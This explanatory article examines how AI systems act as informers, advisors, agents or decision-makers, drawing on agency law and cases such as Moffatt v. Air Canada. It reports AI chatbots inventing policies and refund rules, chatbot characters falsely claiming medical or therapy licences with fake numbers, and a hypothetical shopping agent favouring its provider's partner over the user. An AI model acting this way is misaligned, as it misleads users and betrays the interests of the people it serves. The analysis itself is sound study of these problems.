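# Role ambiguity in AI agents: advisor, agent or decision-maker

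## Four roles and the duties that go with them

Role ambiguity in AI agents occurs when a person cannot easily tell what role an AI system is playing in their affairs. A system can give someone information, recommend a choice, carry out a transaction on their behalf, or settle a question about them, such as whether they qualify for a loan. The legal duties that protect the person change with the role. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, sending or deleting, toward a goal a user has set. Many agents also answer questions and make suggestions, so one conversation can move from one role to another with little to mark the change.

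Suppose a traveller types "find me a cheap flight to Lisbon". A system in the role of informer lists fares. The traveller chooses one and buys it, and until then there is nothing to undo. A system in the role of advisor recommends one fare, perhaps rejecting the cheapest because of a nine-hour layover. The traveller still chooses and pays, though someone who always accepts the first suggestion has let the system do much of the choosing. The person makes the final decision in both cases, and "advisor" can refer to both roles where the difference does not matter.

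An AI agent that holds the traveller's card details might treat the same sentence as an order to buy. The traveller chooses only the goal, and the software selects and pays for the fare. The traveller can reverse the purchase only as far as the airline's fare conditions and consumer law allow. If the trip falls through and the traveller asks for a refund, a system that checks and refuses the claim on the airline's behalf is a decision-maker. The airline chose the rules and its software applied them. The traveller can object, but only the airline, or a court or regulator with power over it, can reverse the outcome.

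The word "find" could mean listing options or buying one. The scope of delegation is what the traveller meant to let the software do, which may be far narrower than what it can technically do with a saved card.

### AI agents and legal agents

Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "agent". In computing, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so a chess program qualifies. A legal agent is a person or company with the power to change someone else's legal position by acting for them, as an estate agent or a lawyer may do. The person they act for is called the principal. Confusion over the word is older than computers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites an English judge, Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that no word was more constantly abused.

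Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, compare the meanings of "agent" in law and computer science. In both fields, an agent acts for someone else, and nobody can write instructions that cover every situation it will meet. A legal agency relationship begins when the agent agrees to serve, whereas one company builds an AI agent and someone else, often a stranger to that company, switches it on. The law also has detailed rules for third parties who deal with an agent and need to know who will honour the bargain, while the standard computer science theory of agents does not include third parties.

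### How legal agency forms and how far it reaches

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, a relationship of trust in which one side must put the other's interests before its own. It arises when a principal shows agreement to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person also agrees. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarise judge-made law. They are not statutes, but American courts often follow them.

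The principal's control distinguishes agency from other relationships of trust. DeMott, who led the drafting of the third Restatement of Agency, explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a principal can issue new instructions midway and can end the legal agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaches a contract. DeMott illustrates this with *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state because they owed it no fiduciary duty and were not subject to its control.

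An agency relationship generally requires no written contract, and what the parties call their arrangement does not determine whether it is an agency. If its overall purpose is to let one party take legally significant steps for another, under the other's control, the first party owes fiduciary duties even if a clause denies any agency. A company that books flights for its users therefore could not avoid these duties just by stating "we are not your agent" if the rest of the service were structured as an agency.

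It can be hard to say when agency begins. For a stockbroker who simply carries out orders, courts have held that it begins when the client gives an order and the broker agrees to execute it. Before that, the two usually deal at arm's length, though there are exceptions. In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), an Illinois court held that a commodities broker had to explain its fees to prospective clients because the fees were complex and the clients had no other way to learn about them. DeMott thinks duties before agency work more like a dimmer than an on-off switch. A traveller chatting with a booking assistant may get no signal that the conversation has moved beyond talk, whereas a client who telephones an order to a broker at least knows that it has.

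Once agency exists, the legal agent has actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe, at the time of acting, that the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes steps the principal never mentioned. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although other services would have cost $100 or $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority to choose the more expensive service, because the task was urgent and the employer had said nothing about cost. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the employer sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spent $150 would have to cover the extra $50.

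Getting a good result does not give an agent more authority than it was granted. The textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent* describes a landowner, Sam, who appoints a broker to find a buyer at no less than $150,000. She finds one who will pay $160,000 and signs the contract of sale herself. Her signature does not bind Sam, because he asked her to find a buyer but did not authorise her to sell. The Lisbon request has the same gap between finding and completing, although many people now expect software to do both.

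Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. A private limit that the third party could not have known about does not defeat it. It can continue after the actual authority ends, for as long as the third party can still reasonably believe that the authority exists. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a guide for companies that sell AI shopping assistants, gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for new products. Under the Restatement's wording, her own assurance would not be enough. The bar's owner must have done something to support it, and making her the manager would probably be enough.

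A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The principal must know the material facts and then either agree or act in a way that justifies others in assuming agreement. If a human travel agent had bought the Lisbon ticket without permission, a traveller who knew this and flew on it anyway would very likely have ratified the purchase. DeMott notes that a principal who repeatedly lets a legal agent overstep without objecting may lead the agent reasonably to conclude that its authority has grown.

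### What a legal agent owes the principal

The duty of loyalty requires a legal agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. DeMott divides it into four prohibitions. The legal agent must not take a material benefit from a third party through its position, deal with the principal on behalf of the opposing side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A legal agent can breach the duty without causing any loss. In *Samba Enterprises v. iMesh*, a 2009 New York case, a firm hired to find a business partner for a client took an undisclosed fee from the company it put forward. The court treated the firm as a disloyal agent. A human travel agent who steered clients toward one airline for a secret commission would also breach the duty.

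Principals can consent to conduct of this kind only if the legal agent acts in good faith and discloses every material fact, except facts the principal already knows or does not want to know. The consent must also concern a particular transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course, so a general waiver at the start of the relationship is not enough.

Three further duties govern how the legal agent does the work:

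- **Care:** the legal agent must show the care, competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances. One who claims special skill must live up to the claim.
- **Obedience:** the legal agent must stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. One who exceeds that authority must make good the principal's loss.
- **Disclosure:** the legal agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to its duties.

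A Florida case, *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016), shows how disclosure and loyalty are connected. A father hired an agent to find a horse for his son. The agent did not tell him important facts about the horse's history, or that he was selling it for its owner. When the father sued, the agent argued that the law treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows, so the father could not have relied on anything false. The court rejected the argument because that rule exists to protect outsiders and gives a legal agent no defence against its own principal.

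Besides compensation, a principal may recover the profit a disloyal agent made. A court may also order the agent to give up its pay for the period of disloyalty, even if the principal can prove no loss.

### Informers, professional advisors and decision-makers

Someone who merely supplies information owes much less. The usual American rule comes from another Restatement, on torts (civil wrongs), in a passage that Tennessee courts follow. A person who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions is liable for the money they lose by justifiably relying on it, if that person failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. The rule concerns accuracy, not loyalty. A fare website that lists its commercial partners first does not break it as long as the fares are right, although consumer law may restrict this. The rule is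 also hard to apply to a holidaymaker, because it refers to business transactions.

Professional advisors owe their clients competent work, and some, especially lawyers, are also fiduciaries. They owe these duties mainly to the client. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes no general duty of care to anyone but the client. Others who relied on a careless misstatement in the audit report can sue only under the rule for informers, and only over a transaction the auditor meant to influence.

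English judges spent more than twenty years trying to separate advice from information, a distinction that also matters for software that gives both. According to the New Law Journal, the scheme that grew out of SAAMCO, a 1997 House of Lords decision, made a professional who gave "advice" liable for all the foreseeable consequences of the transaction, but one who gave "information" liable only for the consequences of the information being wrong. Practitioners struggled to tell the two apart, and in 2017 Lord Sumption criticised the "descriptive inadequacy" of both labels, as the law firm Browne Jacobson recounts in its *Commentary Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton LLP*. Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court returned to the question in *Manchester Building Society (Appellant) v Grant Thornton UK LLP (Respondent)* (2021), a dispute over accountants' advice. A&O Shearman's *New legal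 test for professional negligence* reports that the majority held that the distinction is not a rigid or binary rule. Courts now look objectively at the purpose for which the professional gave the advice. If experienced judges could not reliably sort accountants' statements into information and advice, an ordinary user can hardly be expected to do so with a chatbot's.

A decision-maker, such as a lender or a benefits office, need not put the applicant's interests first. The applicant may still be able to claim a fair process, which commonly means reasons for the decision and a way to challenge it, but this depends on who is deciding and about what. American law requires lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have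 legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation permits such decisions on the basis of contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. A traveller refused a refund by an airline may have fewer protections, because the contract and local rules on passengers' rights set the entitlement, and a private company has no general duty to explain its decisions.

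### Whether a program can be a legal agent

The third Restatement says, in a comment that Kolt quotes, that a "computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" under the common law. "At present", it says, programs are instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. Kolt regards this as the apparent consensus but cautions that the words "at present" suggest that better technology could lead to a different rule. Kolt also notes that the comment cites only one article in support, from 2000, and omits earlier scholarship on the other side.

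Those who disagree with the Restatement start from what the software does. One of them argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Another points out that agency law already expects agents to exercise discretion and sometimes to depart from their instructions, which is what worries people about AI agents. A piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, argues on practical grounds that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would give users and third parties a developed body of protective law, and need not mean granting rights to programs.

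Desai and Riedl reply that agency law would not work on software. A program cannot consent to serve, and it does not fear a lawsuit or the loss of its fee, which are the fears the law relies on to discipline human agents. Some scholars take a middle position, treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the doctrine strengthens as the software becomes more autonomous. Kolt counters with an objection from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine would release the user precisely when the software had gone furthest astray, and would leave the responsibility with the AI system itself. The objection is strong, because greater autonomy makes a program look more like a human agent but does not give it money to pay compensation.

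A program can be treated as a tool and still form contracts for its user. Stern and Greenwood consider that ability well settled under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law on electronic dealings. They also suggest that the provider, the company that builds and runs the shopping assistant, may be the customer's legal agent, a possibility often overlooked in the debate over programs. A court would look at how the customer set up and used the assistant, the terms of service and what outsiders were led to believe. If the court found that the provider was an agent, the provider would owe the full set of duties, including loyalty. Whether legislators or courts should impose such duties on providers generally is a separate question.

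### Five levels of autonomy

Designers of AI agents describe roles in terms of the user's control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the system's capability, because a very capable system can still stop and ask before every step. Its five levels are named after the user's role. The paper illustrates them with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, but they also apply to the flight example.

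| User's role | What the system does with the Lisbon request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises fares when the traveller asks | Directs the whole task and makes the purchase |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with the traveller | Edits the plan and can take over any part of it |
| Consultant | Runs the search, pausing to ask about dates, airports and layovers | Gives feedback, pauses the work and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
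| Approver | Picks a flight and prepares the booking, then asks for confirmation | Approves or rejects the steps that need sign-off |
| Observer | Chooses and buys without asking | Reads the activity log and can shut the system off |

The "consultant" here is the human, who advises the system, whereas an advisor's client would expect to receive advice. The human may also have less control at the upper levels than the role names imply. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests.

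The autonomy scale measures how much the user controls, not whose interests the system serves. Riedl and Desai give an example in which a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the budget and follows the instruction. Someone asked to approve it would see only the $450 offer and would probably accept. A human legal agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, yet the system's place on the scale would be the same whichever seller it picked. Even a system at the lowest level, where the user directs everything, can favour a partner through the fares it displays.

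Feng and colleagues touch on this problem once, in an open question about how a misaligned AI agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit an inattentive user in the approver role to gain more autonomy. Their question concerns a system with the wrong goal, whereas the software in the example of the two prices may be doing exactly what its provider intended. Kolt similarly argues, in discussing loyalty, that there is only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but that for-profit companies build the most advanced ones and nothing ensures by default that these serve only the user.

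The decision-maker fits the scale badly for the same reason. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. A traveller who asks an airline's system for a refund meets that definition, although the system works for the airline and the traveller can't veto its decision or switch it off.

### Three errors about roles

The first two errors described here are forms of role misattribution, a person's false belief about which role an AI system is playing or whose authority it carries. The third begins with the label an institution chooses.

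Users can misunderstand the role of their own system. A traveller may mistake an AI agent for an advisor, ask for a list of fares, and find a charge on their card. Another may make the opposite mistake, reading "the 9:40 is your best option" as a confirmation and arriving at the airport without a ticket. A user may also know that the system will buy, but wrongly assume that it acts only in the user's interests. Clearer screens can help with the first two mistakes. The third is harder to correct because the conflict of interest usually lies in a contract that the user never sees.

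A third party can misjudge whose authority an AI system is acting on. An airline that receives a booking from an AI agent cannot see what the traveller asked for and may assume the traveller approved the fare. A customer who gets an answer from an airline's website chatbot may assume the airline takes responsibility for it. The nearest legal doctrine is apparent authority, which depends on whether the third party's belief was reasonable and on what the supposed principal did to create it. Because the doctrine was made for people and companies, courts must decide how much of it applies when the intermediary is a program. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have litigated the related question of whose permission an AI agent needs to shop through a customer's account.

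An institution can label a system's output as advice even when it works as a decision. Suppose the airline's software only "recommends" refusing the refund, and an employee confirms its recommendations hundreds of times a day without opening the files. The airline can then describe the refusal as a human judgement, although the software's output settled the matter, and the traveller may lose the protections that apply to automated decisions because of that label. Agency law has long put the substance of a relationship above the label the parties give it. How much an institution can gain by calling its system an advisor depends on whether the law on automated decisions does the same.

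## Air Canada's chatbot: when a system speaks for a company

A customer who asks a chatbot on an airline's website about the airline's rules will usually take the reply to be the airline's own. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on whether the airline is responsible for that reply. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, decided the case on written submissions. Jake Moffatt, the passenger, had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

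### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about the reduced rate for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who needed to leave at once, or who had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the site with a policy that excluded requests made after the trip.

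Moffatt bought the outward flight that day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, the return flight for $845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed claiming it after travel. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before flying home. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but pointed to the link and paid no refund.

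Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This much-quoted phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, and the airline may never have said it so directly. Rivers called the submission remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had written the reply, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

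### The elements of the claim

Negligent misrepresentation is the civil wrong of carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. Moffatt never used the term, but Rivers interpreted the claim that way and went through what Canadian law requires to prove it.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's statement was misleading because it contradicted the page it linked to. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but gave little reasoning for this finding. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision doesn't explain the negligence finding more fully. He suggests that Air Canada might have described the chatbot's training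 and testing to argue that it had taken reasonable care even though the answer was wrong.

On reliance, Rivers held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. On the remaining issue of loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, partly because Moffatt had looked into the discount beforehand and pursued the refund diligently afterwards.

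Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers held that a party cannot prove a contractual defence without producing the contract. The decision therefore does not settle whether the terms would have protected the airline if it had filed them.

To calculate damages, Rivers took $380 as the base fare for each flight, added taxes and charges, and concluded that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 for both. Rivers subtracted this from $1,630.36, the total used for the two tickets, to get $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02. Two arithmetic slips reduced the damages. The tickets actually cost $1,640.36, and the components of the reduced outward fare add up to $464.23, not the $474.23 given in the decision. Without these slips, the damages would have been $670.88.

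### Careless information or a binding promise

Moffatt recovered money because the airline had been careless with information, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a promise that bound the airline. A claim based on a promise would have required Moffatt to show that the chatbot's reply was part of the contract, whatever the tariff provided. The negligence claim avoided that dispute. It also suited the facts, because the reply described a supposedly existing refund procedure rather than offering Moffatt a special deal.

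Damages for misrepresentation usually put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for a broken promise put them where they would have been if the promise had been kept. Without the false statement, Moffatt would not have taken those flights at full fare. Yet Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value and awarded the difference between that and the fare Moffatt paid, which is roughly what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had bound the airline.

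Moffatt would probably have recovered the same sum under apparent authority, a doctrine that protects an outsider whose reasonable belief in someone's authority comes from the principal's own conduct. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and a customer could reasonably suppose that these included questions about refunds. But a court would first have had to extend the doctrine to software, and the airline could have argued that customers could easily discover the limit on the chatbot's authority, since the correct policy was one click away. Rivers found that Moffatt's reliance on the reply was reasonable, which suggests that this argument would have failed too. The doctrine would also have spared Moffatt from having to prove carelessness, since even an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could be bound.

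The choice of doctrine matters more when a chatbot offers a bargain. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Syracuse law journal article in favour of applying apparent authority to AI customer service, discusses a February 2026 post on a British legal-advice forum. A business's chat assistant had invented an 80% discount, and a customer then placed an order of more than £8,000. If the business cancelled the order at once, the customer might have lost nothing, and so would have little to claim for being given careless information. Apparent authority could entitle the customer to the goods at the lower price, but only if it was reasonable to believe that the business had let its software cut prices by 80%.

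### How far the decision reaches

*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, and the airline offered the tribunal very little evidence. The chatbot may not have been a language model. Sookman cites an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine reporting that the airline had not used AI to develop it. If that is right, the decision applies long-standing law on programmed computers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), for instance, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. Programmers decided in advance what such a system would do, but a language model's operator does not write its individual answers and may not foresee them.

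### Cursor's "Sam"

In April 2025, a language model answering customer support emails for Anysphere, the company behind the AI programming tool Cursor, invented a login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Cursor was logging users out when they switched between devices. Those who asked customer support why received an email from the model, signed "Sam", which said the logouts were expected under a new policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor was meant to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Some customers cancelled their accounts, according to *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a New York Times report syndicated in The Star.

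Customers could easily form two false beliefs from the email. The first was that a person had written it, which its human name and ordinary format encouraged. In an undated post on the company's forum, *Cursor's Masterful AI Customer Service*, another customer describes being "certain" that a person had written an automated email about a payment problem. The second false belief was that the company had adopted the rule. Customers had asked the company's support service about its own product and received the answer through the same channel, and the answer explained a fault they could see for themselves. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* observes that an invented policy delivered this way carries the same authority for the customer as a real one.

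Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy and that customers could use several machines. He apologised, blaming a "front-line AI support bot", and later traced the logouts to a security update. The company refunded affected users and began labelling AI-generated support replies.

The label corrects the belief that a person wrote the email, but does little to correct the belief that the company adopted the rule. Moffatt seems to have known that the Air Canada chatbot was not an employee, and trusted it anyway. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that, from 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to make clear to users that they are communicating with an AI. This requirement has the same gap, because a customer can know that they are communicating with an AI and still not know whether the company stands behind its answer.

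If a Cursor customer had bought a second subscription because of the email, their claim would have been much like Moffatt's. Customers who only cancelled would find it harder to show a loss, especially after a refund.

### Rulings in 2026

The later case most similar to *Moffatt* is from Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors with a large public following. Someone had asked the company's website chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

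Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its training material consisted only of the company's own accurate texts. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were nevertheless the company's own commercial conduct. The judges relied on an earlier ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts without human involvement. They also reasoned that the company had enough control over the system all along, because after the complaint it quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction to the chatbot and a keyword filter. The court left open whether a company would be liable for a false answer that a user had provoked with a loaded question.

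The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. No patient had to prove reliance or loss, because the case arose under the law on misleading commercial practices. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling as a possible trend toward what is effectively strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. That description fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal had to find carelessness, although it needed little evidence to do so. The Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

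On 28 May 2026, a Munich court attributed the AI summaries in Google's search results to Google itself and granted most of the interim injunction that publishers had requested (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had wrongly linked the publishers to scams, so the ruling concerns harm to outsiders more than customers' trust. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

A Chinese court has ruled that a chatbot's promise did not bind its developer. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When the user objected, the app generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding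 declaration of intent and, according to Sixth Tone, added that the developer had not authorised the system to make one on its behalf. The second point concerns actual authority. An American court applying apparent authority would also ask what the developer had led the user to believe, although few people could reasonably believe that a software company had offered them 100,000 yuan for an error about a campus.

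The Hangzhou court also declined to hold the developer liable for the wrong information. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and ask whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone does not create liability.

DLA Piper found no comparable American decision as of June 2026. But a 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still contest causation and foreseeability. Courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for false statements by their chatbots about the companies' own business, but neither country's highest court has confirmed the rule. It is much less settled whether a company must honour a bargain that its chatbot invents.

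### Disclaimers and the correct page

Companies' best argument is that customers know chatbots make mistakes and can easily check important answers. Air Canada's case was stronger than most because the misleading reply included a link to the correct policy. Companies can also add a warning that answers may be wrong, and argue that a customer who ignores both the warning and the link has chosen to take the risk. The Chinese rulings lend this some support. Liang reports that providers with prominent, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards have so far successfully defended against such claims.

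Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was inherently more trustworthy. The Hamm court went further, finding no basis for assuming that consumers distrust chatbots. It thought that many trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot to communicate with customers if they distrusted such answers. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recount in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the Munich court likewise rejected Google's defence that users can check for themselves.

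The reply is persuasive when the question is about a company's own rules. Air Canada sets its refund policy and can test the chatbot against that policy once for all customers. Otherwise, each customer would have to find and compare the pages alone, sometimes just after a death in the family. The reply is weaker against the developer of a general-purpose app, who has no special knowledge of where a university's campuses are.

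Neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm ruling dealt with an explicit warning beside a chatbot's answer. Sookman notes that Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any website disclaimer. In a negligence claim, a notice that only the linked fare rules apply could make it harder for a customer to show reasonable reliance. Unlike a general reminder that AI can make mistakes, it would tell the customer which text prevails.

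## Chatbots that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers

Air Canada's and Cursor's chatbots misstated their companies' rules. Other chatbots claim to have a state licence to practise as a therapist or doctor, which no company can give them. Licensed therapists and doctors have trained, must keep their clients' confidences and answer to a board that can end their careers. Someone who believes a chatbot is licensed is relying on protections that do not exist.

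### The "licensed" characters

Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI let users create chatbot characters by describing them, and other users can talk to those characters. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* recounts the news site's April 2025 investigation, in which therapy characters on Meta's platform claimed to be licensed and listed their training. The reporter, Samantha Cole, told the podcast network TWiT that "probably 99%" of the characters Cole tried had said they were real therapists. When asked for licence numbers, they gave fake or expired ones.

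In June 2025 a coalition of 22 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission and every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board to investigate Character.AI and Meta, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025). One Character.AI character in the complaint, described as "a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), had exchanged 46 million messages. A Meta character called "therapy: your trusted ear, always here" had 2 million interactions. These figures count messages, so the number of users was much smaller, and nobody knows how many users believed the claims.

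The Federation also built its own character on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say it was licensed. The character still said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a fake licence number on request, so the false claims cannot come only from users' descriptions. Characters probably make these claims because a language model playing a therapist produces what a therapist would plausibly say, and most real therapists are licensed. The characters also promised confidentiality, although the platforms' terms allowed the companies to use the conversations for training and advertising.

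Four US senators wrote to Meta that their staff had replicated many of the journalists' results. By mid-June 2025, Meta had scripted its characters to say they were not licensed in response to prompts about a "licensed therapist". 404 Media found that characters unrelated to therapy gave the same scripted answer whenever the phrase came up. A filter triggered by a phrase does little to stop a character from conducting a therapy session when nobody mentions a licence. In August 2025, the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into both platforms.

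The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess the need for medication, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. The state is seeking an injunction, which its Medical Practice Act allows without proof that anyone was hurt.

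Character.AI has responded to earlier criticism by saying that its characters are fictional, that every chat has a disclaimer, and that characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names carry an extra warning against relying on them for professional advice. This defence is somewhat convincing, since many users knowingly come to the site for role-play. It is less convincing when a user stops role-playing to ask whether the character's licence is real and the character says yes.

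*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. White had to write the doctor's description on some of the sites, so the test shows that the sites allowed the false claim but doesn't measure how often users see it.

### Where information becomes professional advice

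Licensing laws contain title rules, which forbid unlicensed people from calling themselves doctors or therapists, and practice rules, which forbid them from doing that work whatever they call themselves. Giving a false licence number clearly breaks a title rule. Practice rules are harder to apply because they require deciding where general information ends and professional advice begins.

A statement usually counts as professional advice, rather than information, when the speaker applies expert judgement to one person's circumstances. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, to go on selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, because he had written it for the public and had no relationship with any particular reader. By the same reasoning, a web page listing the symptoms of depression is information, but telling someone who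 has described their symptoms that they have depression and should take a certain drug is advice.

A chatbot can move from general information to personal advice within a few messages, without claiming any professional title. Unlike a book, it can ask about the user's situation and fit its next answer to the reply. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT stored details of his substance abuse and gave direct recommendations about getting high, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. OpenAI replied that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

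A chatbot can also exceed its role by giving an accurate answer. In *Interaction Readiness*, Venkatesh (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that may inform a patient but has no authority to diagnose. Venkatesh tested the idea on 50 conversations between university students and an AI tutor whose only instruction was to be a "helpful assistant". The tutor overstepped or misjudged its authority more often than it judged it correctly, for example by writing a student's personal response to a film. The sample is small, and the five people who rated the conversations agreed only about 75% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a general instruction to be helpful leads a system to exceed its role.

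During the conversation, users see a job title, questions about their own life, a confident assessment and perhaps a promise of confidentiality. The denial that the chatbot is a professional is in terms of service that they accepted when they signed up and may not have read. Meta's terms forbid users to "solicit professional advice", and Character.AI prohibits seeking to provide it. On paper, then, a user who confides in a therapy character on Meta's platform is breaking the rules. The Consumer Federation's coalition called it deceptive to promote popular characters that plainly violate such terms. Courts applying agency law also look past labels, and a user who has spent an hour answering a "therapist's" questions has good reason to look past the denial in the terms.

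### Illinois and California

Illinois adopted a practice rule. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act also sets out what licensed therapists themselves may do with AI:

| Use of AI by a licensed therapist | Rule |
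|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and routine messages | Permitted |
| Keeping records and notes, analysing anonymised data, finding outside services | Permitted, but if the therapist records or transcribes the session, the client must first receive written notice and consent |
| Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations | Permitted only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Therapeutic conversation with clients, independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

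The therapist stays responsible for everything the software produces. Under the act, a client does not give consent by accepting general terms of use, the kind of document that the chatbot platforms rely on.

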